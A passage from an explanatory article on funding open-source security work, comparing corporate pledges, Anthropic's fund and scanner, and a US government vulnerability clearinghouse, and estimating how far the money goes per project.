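- The chip company NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance.

Lightwell's $5 billion is 400 times the $12.5 million that AWS and other companies have jointly pledged to open-source security. But a Red Hat engineer told Poireault that Lightwell is meant to serve Red Hat's enterprise customers when the package versions they use are at risk. The money could pay for backports, which volunteers often don't have time to make. The volunteer benefits only if Red Hat's engineers also contribute their fixes to the original project, and the online shop benefits only if it can get the fixes without being a customer.

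The money for open source more broadly doesn't go far. If the $12.5 million and Anthropic's separate $35 million fund were split equally among the 680 projects on Anthropic's list, each would receive about $70,000, once. That would pay for an experienced developer for less than six months, assuming a cost of $150,000 a year. An equal split would be wasteful because some projects have far more reports than others, but however the money is divided, it would pay for only about 317 developers for one year.

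Free scanning, such as Anthropic's OSS Scanner, is cheaper to provide than skilled staff, such as the researchers in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, but it adds to the maintainer's work. Skilled staff are more useful to a maintainer who is already behind.

The US government is trying to coordinate some of this work. In July it launched Gold Eagle, a program to receive vulnerability reports and speed up patching for open-source software and critical infrastructure. The cybersecurity agency CISA, other departments and private companies are expected to take part. A central clearinghouse could merge duplicate reports before they reach a maintainer, which would help with the problem Torvalds described at Linux, but somebody would still have to write the patches.

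These programs may also overlook small projects. Companies tend to fund software they know they use, and the online shop's programmer had never heard of the logging library. A coalition that relies on its members to name their critical components could miss such a library, so it needs an inventory of indirect dependencies before it decides where to send money and staff.
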